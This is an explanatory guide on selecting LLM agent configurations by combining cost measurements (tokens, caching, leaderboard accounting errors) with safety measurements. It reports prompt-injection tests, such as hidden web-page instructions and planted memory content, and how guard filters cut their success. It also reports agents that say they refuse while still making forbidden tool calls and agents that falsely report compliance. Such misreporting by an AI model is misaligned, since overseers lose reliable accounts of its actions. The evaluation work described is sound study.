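# Choosing Which Language-Model Agent to Deploy: Combining Cost and Safety Measurements

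## What is being chosen, and the example used throughout

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair software and do research. Whoever deploys one has to choose a model, write its instructions, connect its tools, and decide how much it may spend and what it must never do. Each combination of these settings has its own running cost and rate of harmful mistakes, and the cheapest may not be the safest. The deployer therefore has to weigh cost and harm together, along with whether the agent does its job.

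### Agents, episodes and tokens

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes how surrounding software turns the model into an agent by carrying memory from one call to the next and giving it tools to act with. This software is usually called the harness, though some papers call it a scaffold. In its simplest form, the harness sends the model a prompt, carries out the action specified in the model's output, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit. The difference between an agent and an ordinary chatbot is one of degree. According to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), a system is more of an agent the more complex its surroundings are, the less supervision it needs, and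 the more the model itself determines the next step.

An episode is one complete run of an agent on one task, from the request to the final answer, action or stop. For example, suppose a customer tells a shop's support agent that a parcel never came. The agent looks up the order, reads the carrier's tracking record, checks the refund policy, issues the refund and writes a reply. This is one episode, although the harness has to call the model at least five times. Both cost and harm are properties of the whole episode, since a refund to the wrong person may result from an order number that the model misread three calls earlier.

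Providers charge for these calls by the token, which is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Input tokens are the text the harness sends to the model: instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. Output tokens are the text the model writes, usually including any reasoning it does before answering. An output token normally costs several times as much as an input token. Cached input tokens repeat the opening of a recent call. The provider has kept that text in processed form and charges less for it.

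The cache matters because an agent's harness resends much of the same text with each call. By the fifth call in the parcel episode, the model has already received nearly all of the prompt four times. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in several harnesses. One harness, openJiuwen, drew 94 to 99% of its input tokens from the cache, compared with 49 to 77% for the others. Two agents with equally long prompts can therefore cost quite different amounts.

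### What a deployer can change

A configuration is everything the deployer can set. Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight parts, each of which can fail on its own. The table below lists these eight parts and adds the model, the guard model (a separate model or classifier that checks inputs, outputs or actions and can block them) and the router (a component that sends each request to a cheaper or more expensive model).

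| Part of the configuration | What it controls | In a support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model and reasoning effort | Which model runs, and how much it reasons before it acts | A large model at high effort |
| Orchestration and planning | The order of steps, and when to stop | Look up the order before discussing a refund |
| Context and memory | What the model sees on each call and what persists afterwards | This customer's orders, and no one else's |
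| Tools | The actions on offer | Order search, refund, reply |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions | The refund policy, written out in the prompt |
| Sandbox | Which systems the agent can reach at all | The order database only |
| Permissions | Which actions run freely, need approval or never run | Refunds above $100 wait for a person |
| Verification and logging | Checks on results, and records of what happened | Compare the refund with the amount paid |
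| Runtime | Retries, timeouts and limits | Stop after 20 calls |
| Guard model | What to block | Replies that contain another person's address |
| Router | Which model gets which request | Tracking questions go to the small model |

Some of these parts look alike but protect against different things. The model may ignore an instruction in the prompt not to refund without proof of purchase, whereas a permission rule stops the refund whatever the model writes. The sandbox and the permissions can also fail separately. An agent that never leaves its sandbox can still pay the wrong customer, because the refund tool is available inside the sandbox.

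The number of combinations grows quickly. Four models, three levels of reasoning effort, three prompts, two permission policies and a guard model that is on or off already make 144 configurations. *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) notes that deployers mostly handle this with fixed templates or hand-tuned rules of thumb.

### Why the model is the wrong unit

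The same model behaves and costs differently when the rest of the agent changes, so choosing a model from a leaderboard is not enough. Li and colleagues tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands harness and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In a leaner harness called PI, GPT-6 Astra did better, solving 38 to Claude's 19. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in a third harness, DeepSeek Harness, where it also solved fewer tasks. Most of the extra cost came from calling the model more often, 11,879 times for the whole task set compared with 2,560 in PI.

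Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) gives good reason to be careful with the scores, though not with the costs. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses, then repeated the same combinations unchanged. On 45 hard software-repair tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did simply repeating the run. Li and colleagues scored each task only once, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could well disappear in a second run. The 19-task deficit in PI is much harder to attribute to chance. Liu and Han did find large effects for particular pairings of model and harness, but in opposite directions. With one model, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses, apparently because it did not continue answers that reached the output limit. With another model, it scored 14 points higher than one of them. Depending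 on the model, the most expensive harness cost anywhere from less than 10% more than the cheapest to 3 or 4 times as much. A deployer who changes the harness should therefore measure the cost again, and should not assume that the success rate has changed just because one test run scored higher.

Safety also depends on the pairing of model and harness. In *HarnessSafe*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted hostile content in an agent's memory, tools or saved files and tested whether a later, innocent request triggered it. Their score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher the earlier the attack stops. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.4 in the Claude Code harness and 62.3 in Codex CLI. In Claude Code, scores ranged from 22.7 to 58.7 depending on the model. *AgentS4D* (2026), which tested 20 pairings of harness and model, also found that even the model with the best results against attacks still acted unsafely,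 and that how often it did so varied with the harness.

Filters can matter more than either. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic reports tests in which professional attackers tried to hijack its models in a web browser by hiding instructions in the pages the agent read. They succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 with no safeguards, but in only 0.08% (one of 1,290) when one filter checked incoming content and another checked outgoing actions. The record of a configuration should specify which filters it uses, because some work much better than others. In an earlier test, described in a post on browser agents, Anthropic measured attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 of 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones.

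The effects of reasoning settings are hard to predict. In the same system card, turning reasoning off cut Opus 4.8's unfiltered attack success rate from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser but raised it from 7.03% to 17.44% in a coding test. More reasoning can also cost less. In *OpenRUA* (2026), where coding agents controlled robots, moving GPT-6 Astra from medium to high effort raised its success rate from 62.5% to 69.0% and lowered the mean cost per episode from $11.8 to $10.0, even though the model wrote more on each turn.

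Limits on tokens and tool calls are part of the configuration for the same reason. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave each run a budget of five million tokens, and the harness cut off the 21 of 60 runs that exhausted it. Some agents did substantially better when those 21 runs were repeated without the cut-off. In *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, raising the cap on tool calls from five to ten improved success across the models, but raising it to fifteen added almost nothing. A success rate measured under one limit may therefore not hold under another.

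Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, draw the general conclusion that deployers should compare the whole policy by which each system handles a request, including when it calls a larger model, when it checks its work and when it hands over to a person. They argue for this without running an experiment, but the measurements above support their conclusion.

### Ceiling, gate, dominance and frontier

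A cost ceiling is the most that a configuration may spend, either on average over many episodes or, as a hard limit, in each episode. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developers of SWE-agent, an early coding agent, stopped any run that reached $4.

A safety gate is a limit on harm that a configuration must meet before its cost or capability is considered. Abbas and colleagues base their method on this order. They first exclude configurations that exceed the limits on severe harm, then compare the rest on value.

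One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The deployer can discard a dominated configuration without deciding how many dollars it is worth to avoid a harmful episode, because choosing the better configuration involves no trade-off between cost and safety.

The Pareto frontier is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates. Moving from one point on it to another always means doing worse on at least one measure. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) applies it to complete combinations of model, agent design and prompt, first comparing them on accuracy and energy use, then adding response time.

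A published table shows how many options this can remove. *DreamGuard* (2026) compares one agent without a guard and with seven guards, on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. Without a guard, the agent had a safety rate of 18.75% and a utility rate of 94.23%. With the DreamGuard guard, the rates were 72.92% and 90.38%. The other six guards were all less safe than DreamGuard, and none had a higher utility rate, so the frontier consists of two options, no guard and DreamGuard. The figures come from DreamGuard's developers and from only 100 cases, and they leave out what each guard costs to run. A guard that looks dominated here might return to the frontier if it were much cheaper.

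### The invented example

The following example and all its numbers are invented. A shop wants to deploy a support agent that can issue refunds. An episode is harmful if the agent makes an unauthorised refund or discloses another customer's data. The shop ran each of five configurations on 1,000 test episodes drawn from the traffic the agent will handle.

| Configuration | Task success | Mean cost per episode | Harmful episodes in 1,000 |
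|---|---|---|---|
| A: large model alone | 90% | $0.30 | 6 |
| B: large model with guard model | 88% | $0.34 | 2 |
| C: small model alone | 78% | $0.05 | 24 |
| D: small model with guard model | 76% | $0.07 | 7 |
| E: router with guard model | 85% | $0.13 | 4 |

The safety gate is 1% harmful episodes, or 10 in 1,000. The cost ceiling is a mean of $0.20 per episode.

The example puts both harms under one gate to keep the arithmetic simple. Abbas and colleagues would separate them, because the shop can put a price on a mistaken refund, whereas they class disclosing sensitive personal data as a harm that should be limited and never priced. A real shop might well want a second, stricter gate for disclosures.

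All five configurations are on the Pareto frontier, meaning that none dominates another. A has the highest success rate, B the fewest harmful episodes and C the lowest cost, so no other configuration dominates them. Only C is cheaper than D, but C does harm more than three times as often. Only C and D are cheaper than E, but both succeed less often.

No mixture of the other configurations beats E either. Kapoor and colleagues note that a deployer can send a random share of requests to one configuration and the rest to another, and they remove from the frontier any configuration that such a mixture beats. A mixture of 32% A and 68% C costs $0.13, the same as E, but succeeds in about 82% of episodes, compared with 85% for E. No other mixture at that price succeeds more often.

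The result depends on all three columns. Without the harm column, A would dominate B and C would dominate D, because in each pair the guard model raises the cost and lowers the success rate by two points. A team that compared only cost and success rate would therefore reject both guarded configurations.

Real measurements conflict in much the same way. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compares seven configurations of a retail agent and counts "false passes", in which the agent's failed work is accepted as successful. The minimal configuration succeeded in 37.9% of runs and had a false-pass rate of 58.3%. Adding a verifier raised the cost by about a fifth, lowered the false-pass rate to 21.0%, and gave a success rate of 40.2%. The full harness had the lowest false-pass rate, 18.3%, but it cost more than five times as much as the minimal configuration and succeeded less often,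 at 35.9%. The groups of runs differed in size and the comparison was not paired, so the smaller differences are imprecise. Still, none of these three configurations dominates another.

The shop therefore needs something beyond the table. On the raw counts C misses the gate and A and B exceed the ceiling, which leaves D and E to a rule for choosing and a statistical test. The whole task runs in this order:

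1. Measure what an episode costs in each configuration, counting failures as well as successes.
2. Measure how often each configuration does harm.
3. Find out what the safety measures add to the bill, and what the savings do to safety.
4. Set the cost ceiling and the safety gate.
5. Fix the rule that turns cost, harm and success into one choice.
6. Search for good candidates where there are too many configurations to test them all.
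7. Test whether the chosen configuration really passes the gate, or only got lucky in the sample.
8. Record the decision and its reasons, and test the configuration again once it is in use.

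## Measuring what an episode costs

The shop's table lists the average cost per episode for each configuration, such as $0.13 for E. To calculate it, the shop records everything it pays during each of the 1,000 test episodes, adds up the payments and divides by 1,000. Failed episodes count too, because the provider also charges for them.

### The formula

The cost of one episode is the sum, over all its model calls, of

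*fresh input tokens × fresh price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price,*

plus tool fees and staff time.

Fresh input is text that the provider has not cached. The sum covers every call the episode triggers: calls to the main model, to a guard model, to a router if the router is a model, and any call the harness repeats after an error. Each model has its own prices, so the shop prices each model's calls separately. Tool fees are charges for services such as web searches or address checks. Staff time is the time people spend approving or reviewing what the agent does. If one episode in fifty needs an approval, and each approval costs $1.50 in staff time, approvals add $0.03 to the average episode.

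When a request is retried, a harness that logs only the successful attempt will understate the episode's cost if the provider also charged for the failed attempts.

Input, cached input and output tokens have different prices because the hardware does different work for each. Pixis, a software vendor, explains that a model processes its whole input in one parallel pass but generates its output one token at a time, with each token depending on all those before it. When input is cached, the provider skips most of the input pass.

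### Why the bill grows faster than the conversation

Since the harness usually resends the history, each prompt is longer than the last. Suppose the first prompt has *S* tokens and each turn adds *g* tokens, made up of the model's output and the result of its action. The second call then carries *S + g* tokens, the third *S + 2g*, and so on. Over *n* calls, the total input is

*nS + g × n(n − 1)/2.*

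In a long episode the second term dominates, and it grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

Suppose an episode of 30 turns starts with 4,000 tokens and adds 1,500 per turn, of which 500 are output. The last prompt has 47,500 tokens, but the 30 prompts together have 772,500, while output totals only 15,000. If the agent needs 60 turns, output doubles to 30,000 tokens and input rises 3.7 times, to almost 2.9 million. Doubling the turns therefore more than doubles the cost. Thirty turns is a realistic length. Braintrust (2026), which sells software for monitoring agents, analysed 1,781 runs on six benchmarks and counted an average of about 27 model calls per run.

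Caching lowers the price of repeated text, but the total amount of text still grows with the square of the number of turns. In the example, the provider can serve 73% of the second prompt from its cache and 97% of the thirtieth. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis describes the same pattern in agent traffic, where the cached share of input approaches 100% as turns accumulate. Cached input can still be a large share of the cost. Alderson's *Watch out for cache read costs* describes a hypothetical 20-turn session that starts with 60,000 tokens. With Claude Opus 5 it costs $2.32, of which 45% is for cached input, 44% for fresh input and 11% for output. Shorter answers would therefore save little directly, although they would also shorten every later prompt.

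### One episode, two price lists

The provider's discount on cached input determines how much caching saves and can determine which model is cheaper. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) lists the developers' prices for two models of similar ability. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for NIST, the US standards institute.) Per million tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $1.74 for fresh input, $0.0145 for cached input and $3.48 for output. GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50, respectively. The table applies these prices to the 30-turn episode.

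| | Tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without caching** | | | |
| Fresh input | 772,500 | $1.3442 | $0.5794 |
| Output | 15,000 | $0.0522 | $0.0675 |
| Total | 787,500 | $1.3964 | $0.6469 |
| **With caching** | | | |
| Fresh input | 47,500 | $0.0827 | $0.0356 |
| Cached input | 725,000 | $0.0105 | $0.0544 |
| Output | 15,000 | $0.0522 | $0.0675 |
| Total | 787,500 | $0.1454 | $0.1575 |

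Without caching, this episode costs more than twice as much on DeepSeek as on OpenAI, but with caching it costs about 8% less. The order reverses because nearly all the input is repeated text, and DeepSeek charges less than 1% of its uncached price for cached input, whereas OpenAI charges 10%.

The calculation assumes that the whole previous prompt is in the cache at each call, that the cache never expires between turns, and that the provider charges the fresh price only for the newest 1,500 tokens and nothing for writing to the cache. It also assumes that both models take the same number of turns and write the same amount, which real models seldom do.

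The first assumption is fragile. The order reverses only if at least 92% of the input comes from the cache, and the share in the example is 94%. Only one of the harnesses that Li and colleagues compared reached 92%, and the others reached at most 77%. At 77%, the same episode would cost $0.37 with DeepSeek and $0.25 with GPT-5.4 mini. Small design choices in a harness can lose the discount. For example, putting the current time at the top of the prompt makes each prompt start differently. Deployers should therefore take the cached share from their own logs, not from the provider's description.

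### From one episode to an average

Episodes vary widely in cost. Across 289 programming and hacking tasks, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that tasks that would take a person longer also took more tokens to solve, even for the tested agent that used the fewest. Traffic that mixes short and long tasks will therefore contain a few very expensive episodes.

Suppose that among the shop's 1,000 test episodes with configuration E, 900 cost $0.08, 90 cost $0.40 and 10 cost $2.20. The mean is $0.13, as in the table, but the median is $0.08. The ten most expensive episodes account for 17% of the spending. The shop needs the mean for its budget, because the mean times the number of episodes is the bill. The high percentiles show how expensive a single episode can get, which matters when setting a hard spending limit. The episodes in that range are also the ones to read when looking for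 agents stuck in loops.

Rare expensive episodes also make small tests unreliable. A sample of 100 episodes would miss the $2.20 episodes entirely more than a third of the time, and the shop would then estimate the mean at about $0.11. Costs can also differ considerably between repeated runs of the same task. *What should count as evidence for a token-saving agent tool?*, a developer's forum post, reports two runs of a large code-rewriting task under each of three setups. The costs of the two runs differed by 31 to 52%, more than the apparent effect of the add-ons under test. Two runs per setup are very little evidence, but they are enough to show that the developer could not have measured the add-ons' effect with one run each.

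Cost per success is total spending divided by the number of tasks completed correctly. For the shop, it is $0.06 for C, $0.09 for D, $0.15 for E, $0.33 for A and $0.39 for B. This is the same order as for cost per episode, but the two measures can rank agents differently. For example, an agent that costs $0.10 per episode and succeeds half the time costs $0.20 per success, while one that costs $0.15 per episode and succeeds nine times in ten costs about $0.17 per success.

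Cost per success makes sense as a price if the deployer can simply try again until the task succeeds, or if a failure costs nothing beyond the tokens. Neither holds for a customer whose parcel is missing. Suppose a member of staff has to take over every failed episode, at $3 each. Leaving aside the cost of any harm, the average cost per request becomes:

| Configuration | Agent's own cost | Staff cost of failures | Total |
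|---|---|---|---|
| E | $0.13 | $0.45 | $0.58 |
| A | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| B | $0.34 | $0.36 | $0.70 |
| C | $0.05 | $0.66 | $0.71 |
| D | $0.07 | $0.72 | $0.79 |

C was by far the cheapest and is now second from last. The shop's $0.20 ceiling covers only the agent's own costs, and the shop pays its support staff from another budget. Whoever sets such a ceiling should say which costs it includes, because a team that sees only its own budget would choose C and pass the expense on to the support desk.

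### How CAISI compares costs

When CAISI compares two models, it instead averages what each spent on only the benchmark tasks that both solved. On this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. CAISI left out two other benchmarks, one because the method cannot yet handle partial scores and the other because of technical problems with a test run.

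Restricting the average to shared successes keeps a model from looking expensive because it solved additional hard tasks, which take more tokens. However, the method ignores money spent on failures. Suppose two agents each spend $0.10 on the tasks they both solve. On tasks beyond its ability, one gives up after $0.05 and the other keeps trying until it has spent $2. CAISI's method would rate their costs as equal, although the second agent could easily cost many times more to run.

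How much this matters depends on how often the models fail. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, both models scored 32%, so the cost comparison can cover at most about a third of the challenges. On a science quiz where they scored 90% and 87%, it covers at least three quarters of the questions. The comparison therefore leaves out the most on hard agentic tasks, where an agent can also waste the most.

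CAISI excluded US models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini for comparison. But a model with a high price per token can still be cheap per episode if it needs fewer turns, and the price filter would have excluded it before anyone measured its cost per episode.

Cost rankings also go out of date quickly. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that one US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model, with similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the US model as GPT-5 mini. Within eight months, new models and new prices had reversed this comparison on most of the benchmarks tested.

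### Weighted tokens

CAISI also limits how long each run can go on, using weighted tokens instead of dollars. A weighted count multiplies the number of tokens of each kind by a fixed weight and adds the results. This lets CAISI apply the same limit to different models without tying it to any company's current prices. In the V4 Pro evaluation, agents could use 1 million weighted tokens on the hacking challenges and on a code-porting benchmark, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. These limits can affect success as well as cost. CAISI says its token budget is one likely reason its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

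CAISI defines its weights in an appendix to its 2025 DeepSeek report. GitHub's *Effective Tokens Specification* uses a comparable scheme, with default weights of 1 for fresh input, 0.1 for cached input, and 4 each for output and reasoning. With these weights, the cached 30-turn episode comes to 47,500 + 72,500 + 60,000 = 180,000 effective tokens, compared with 787,500 actual tokens.

Effective tokens are a reasonable way to limit work but a poor way to estimate a bill. The weights are fairly close to OpenAI's price ratios for GPT-5.4 mini, where cached input costs a tenth as much as fresh input and output costs six times as much. For DeepSeek, cached input costs less than a hundredth as much as fresh input, and output costs twice as much. Multiplying the 180,000 effective tokens by each model's fresh-input price gives $0.31 for DeepSeek and $0.135 for GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek again appears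 more than twice as expensive, although it is actually slightly cheaper. GitHub lets users change the weights but requires them to disclose the ones they used, which is useful because weights that suit one model can misstate another's cost.

### Why evaluators began to report cost

The case for cost-controlled agent evaluation goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024), which showed that accuracy alone can be misleading because an agent can raise it by spending more. If a programming task comes with tests, for example, an agent can keep generating programs until one passes. AlphaCode, an early programming system, solved close to none of its problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. An agent may therefore top a leaderboard because it spent more rather than because its design is better.

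The researchers compared three elaborate published agents with very simple ones on 164 short programming problems. One simple agent, called "warming", asked GPT-4 again whenever its program failed the example tests, up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more than warming, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more. The problems were easy by later standards, and the researchers acknowledged that elaborate designs might still be worthwhile on harder ones. Their argument for reporting cost holds either way, because accuracy figures alone would not have shown that retrying achieved similar results for less money.

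The same work separates fixed from variable costs. A deployer pays a fixed cost once, for example to tune the prompt or run the evaluation, and a variable cost every time the agent runs. On a question-answering task, the researchers spent more on an automatic search for shorter prompts, which cut the variable cost by 53% with one model and 41% with another, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks. If the shop spends $500 on a similar search and expects 100,000 episodes, the search adds half a cent to the cost of each episode.

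They also argued that deployers should measure cost in dollars rather than use a technical proxy. Mistral, a model developer, had advertised a model by plotting performance against active parameters, the parameters used to process each token. By that measure, its Mixtral 8x7B looked about as cheap as Llama 2 13B, but one hosting company charged twice as much for Mixtral. Scientists comparing training methods have reason to avoid dollars, because prices change for reasons unrelated to the method, but deployers need to measure those prices as they change.

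### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

The same group then applied the idea on a larger scale. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, often in more than one harness. The leaderboard, known as HAL, is based on 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. For each benchmark, it plots accuracy against cost in dollars and marks the Pareto frontier.

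The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, less than a third of the models were on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on the frontier in seven benchmarks, though often because of its low cost and not because it did well. On HAL's customer-service leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, it is on the frontier with 28% accuracy at a total cost of $0.31. That accuracy is too low for a shop that needs at least 75% of its requests handled correctly.

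Replacing dollars with tokens changes which models are on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks on which it ran, but on the dollar frontier in only one. It used tokens efficiently but was rarely worth its price of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. The token frontier is not a guide to what to buy today, but it does indicate which models would become attractive if their prices fell. Price cuts can be large. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release.

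The token prices used in a calculation can, on their own, greatly change the measured cost. HAL's page *DeepSeek V3.1* lists a cost of $4.38 for a run that scored 20% on a benchmark of reproducing scientific papers, using prices of $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.80 per million output tokens. Another version of the page, *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)*, uses prices of $0.60 and $1.70 and lists $12.55 for what appears to be the same run. A deployer who records the count of each kind of token, as well as dollar totals, can recalculate every result when a price changes.

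HAL's dollar figures also do not account for caching, according to the airline page, which limits their use in a budget. In the 30-turn example, leaving out caching overstates the cost of GPT-5.4 mini by a factor of about four and that of DeepSeek V4 Pro by a factor of almost ten. The error therefore distorts the comparison between models as well as each model's cost, and it affects long episodes most.

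### When the measurement itself is wrong

An outside audit, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026), found that some of HAL's cost figures were wrong. Liu recalculated results on HAL and a second leaderboard, τ²-bench, from their published logs, without running any agent.

HAL records model calls with tracing software, which writes an entry, called a span, for each step. When one piece of code passes a call on to another, both write a span with the same token counts. HAL's software added up the token counts from every span, so it counted some calls twice. Reported usage was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. Of the 94 leaderboard rows that Liu could match to logs, 44 showed a doubled cost. For example, the airline page lists Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning at $149.98 for a run that cost $74.99.

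HAL doubled some agents' costs but not others', depending on the harness and the provider, so some agents look more expensive relative to others than they are. This doesn't change the order when the difference is large. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, Princeton University's *HAL* lists one agent at $1.74 and another at $111.11, with the same accuracy of 9.2%. Liu found no doubling for the first agent's harness and frequent doubling for the second's. Even at half the listed price, the second agent would cost about 32 times as much as the first. HAL's finding about the most expensive model probably also holds, at least where its rivals were ten times cheaper. Where two agents' listed costs differ by less than a factor of two, the one listed as cheaper may be more expensive.

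To check for this error, Liu recommends adding up only the outermost spans and printing the ratio of the sum of all spans to that total. A ratio of exactly two indicates the bug. Braintrust's *Nested LLM call counting discrepancy* documents the same weakness in other software, where a single call shows up as four. A deployer can also compare the logged cost of a day's runs with the provider's invoice, which readers of a leaderboard cannot do.

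The audit found that the airline benchmark recorded some successes as failures, which inflates cost per success. The benchmark's grader runs only when an episode formally ends. HAL's general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and stopped in a way that did not count as an ending, so the software recorded a failure without grading its work. Only 51% of its episodes had been graded, compared with 98% for an agent built for the benchmark. When Liu graded the rest by the benchmark's own rule, the general agent's accuracy on tasks involving the database rose from 30% to 43%, which erased a 13-point gap between the two agents. The regrading reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings among 27 runs of the two agents.

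An accuracy of 30% instead of 43% makes cost per success look 1.4 times its true value. If the cost in the same row were also doubled, the figure would be 2.9 times its true value, and nothing in the row would look odd. The remedy is to report the share of episodes the grader scored and to list the others as ungraded instead of failed. In its test, the shop should confirm that the grader scored all 1,000 episodes of each configuration before calculating cost per success.

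Some logs also contained actions that the agent had never taken. To determine the correct final state of the database, the grader ran the correct actions itself, and the software wrote them into the same list as the agent's. This happened in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record shows the complete correct sequence. Anyone who uses such a log to calculate tool fees or look for forbidden actions will count some of the grader's tool calls as the agent's. Liu suggests labelling every logged action with its origin.

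On τ²-bench, the errors came from changes to the grading software. When Liu applied a newer version to old records of four models on airline tasks, 77 of 800 results changed and two models swapped places. On telecom tasks, the newer version failed to recognise the type of four files and ran without some of the necessary tools. It still printed results for those files, with scores 59 to 82 points lower. On banking tasks, even a correct and announced repair moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A deployer who compares this month's configuration with last month's should therefore score both with the same version of the grader and record the version number with the results.

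Liu studied only two leaderboards, so the expectation that others have similar faults is an inference from how such software is built. The findings about HAL are well supported, because its maintainers reproduced all three in their own archive. They added warnings to the leaderboard in October 2026 but had not recalculated the costs as of 3 November, so a figure copied from HAL may still be twice what the run cost.

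## Measuring how often an agent does harm

The last column of the shop's table gives the rate of harmful episodes, such as 4 in 1,000 for configuration E. To measure this rate, the shop must decide which events count as harm, what to divide them by, and who labels each episode. These choices can change the rate by a factor of several even if the agent stays the same.

### What each measure counts

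People use the word "safety" for at least five different measures. The table below calculates them for configuration E, using some invented details. Three of the four harmful episodes were unauthorised refunds, and in the fourth the agent disclosed another customer's address. The agent issued 150 refunds in all. Of the 1,000 requests, 960 were legitimate, and in the other 40, customers wanted something the refund policy does not allow. None was a deliberate attack, so the shop staged 200 attacks in a separate test.

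| Measure | What it counts | What it divides by | Configuration E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | Episodes with a forbidden reply | All episodes | 1 of 1,000 = 0.1% |
| Forbidden actions | Episodes with a forbidden action | All episodes | 3 of 1,000 = 0.3% |
| Policy violations | Refunds that break the policy | All refunds issued | 3 of 150 = 2% |
| Attack success rate | Attacks that achieve their aim | All attacks attempted | 40 of 200 = 20% |
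| Over-refusal rate | Legitimate requests refused | All legitimate requests | 24 of 960 = 2.5% |

The same three refunds give a rate of 0.3% per episode and 2% per refund. A refund is a policy-critical action, one that a policy allows only under certain conditions. The shop needs the rate per episode for its gate, but the rate per refund is better for forecasting. If refunds doubled after Christmas, the shop should expect about six unauthorised ones in every 1,000 episodes.

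A rate per episode also depends on how long the episodes are. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested a guard on the recorded calls of 114 multi-agent runs, about 15 calls per run. The guard wrongly blocked something in 12 of the 18 harmless runs, or 67%, but a single wrong block is enough to count against a whole run. A guard that wrongly blocked 7% of calls, independently of each other, would do so at least once in about two thirds of 15-call runs. To allow for differences in length, the survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) divides the number of times a supervisor steps in by the number of steps as well as by the number of episodes.

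The choice of denominator can also make one model look much safer than another. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and sent them requests designed to draw out forbidden tool calls. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of episodes, compared with 21 to 33% for the other five models. But Claude made no tool call at all in 74% of its episodes. Among episodes with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24% of the time.

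Claude's lead came mainly from avoiding tools, as Cartagena and Teixeira conclude. In most of the six fields, they counted any call to a data tool as forbidden, so avoiding the tool was the right response, and the results don't show whether Claude was cautious or merely inactive. To find out, a deployer has to check how often the agent uses the same tools when a legitimate task requires them. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for five open models in *Behavior Beyond Text*. Command R 7B called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B, so its low rate of harm partly reflects how rarely it used tools at all.

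### Why actions need their own check

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can write "I can't help with that" and still call the forbidden tool, and an evaluator who reads only the replies would mark that episode as safe. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final text in 266 of Cartagena and Teixeira's episodes, and in 211 of these (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. A prompt that stressed safety made this much rarer, but 219 cases remained across the six models.

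Gupta and colleagues measured the same gap by sending each model the same 384 harmful requests in plain chat and with tools available. Models made unsafe tool calls on between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3 14B) of the requests they had refused in chat. These are fairly small, older models, so the percentages may not apply to a current one. Even so, a deployer should not take a refusal rate measured in chat as evidence of how an agent will act.

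An agent's account of its own work can be false, so it needs to be checked. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases and Muse Glimmer 30B in 12 of 19, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of 10 cases and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in none of 5. The judge (the model or person that labels an episode as harmful or not) therefore needs the log of tool calls.

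### Actions that are harmful only in context

Even a complete record of the last action may not be enough to show whether an agent did harm. Suppose the shop's agent sends an order notification. This is normal if the message goes to the customer who placed the order, but a data leak if the agent picked the wrong contact three steps earlier. The call to the sending tool can look the same in both cases.

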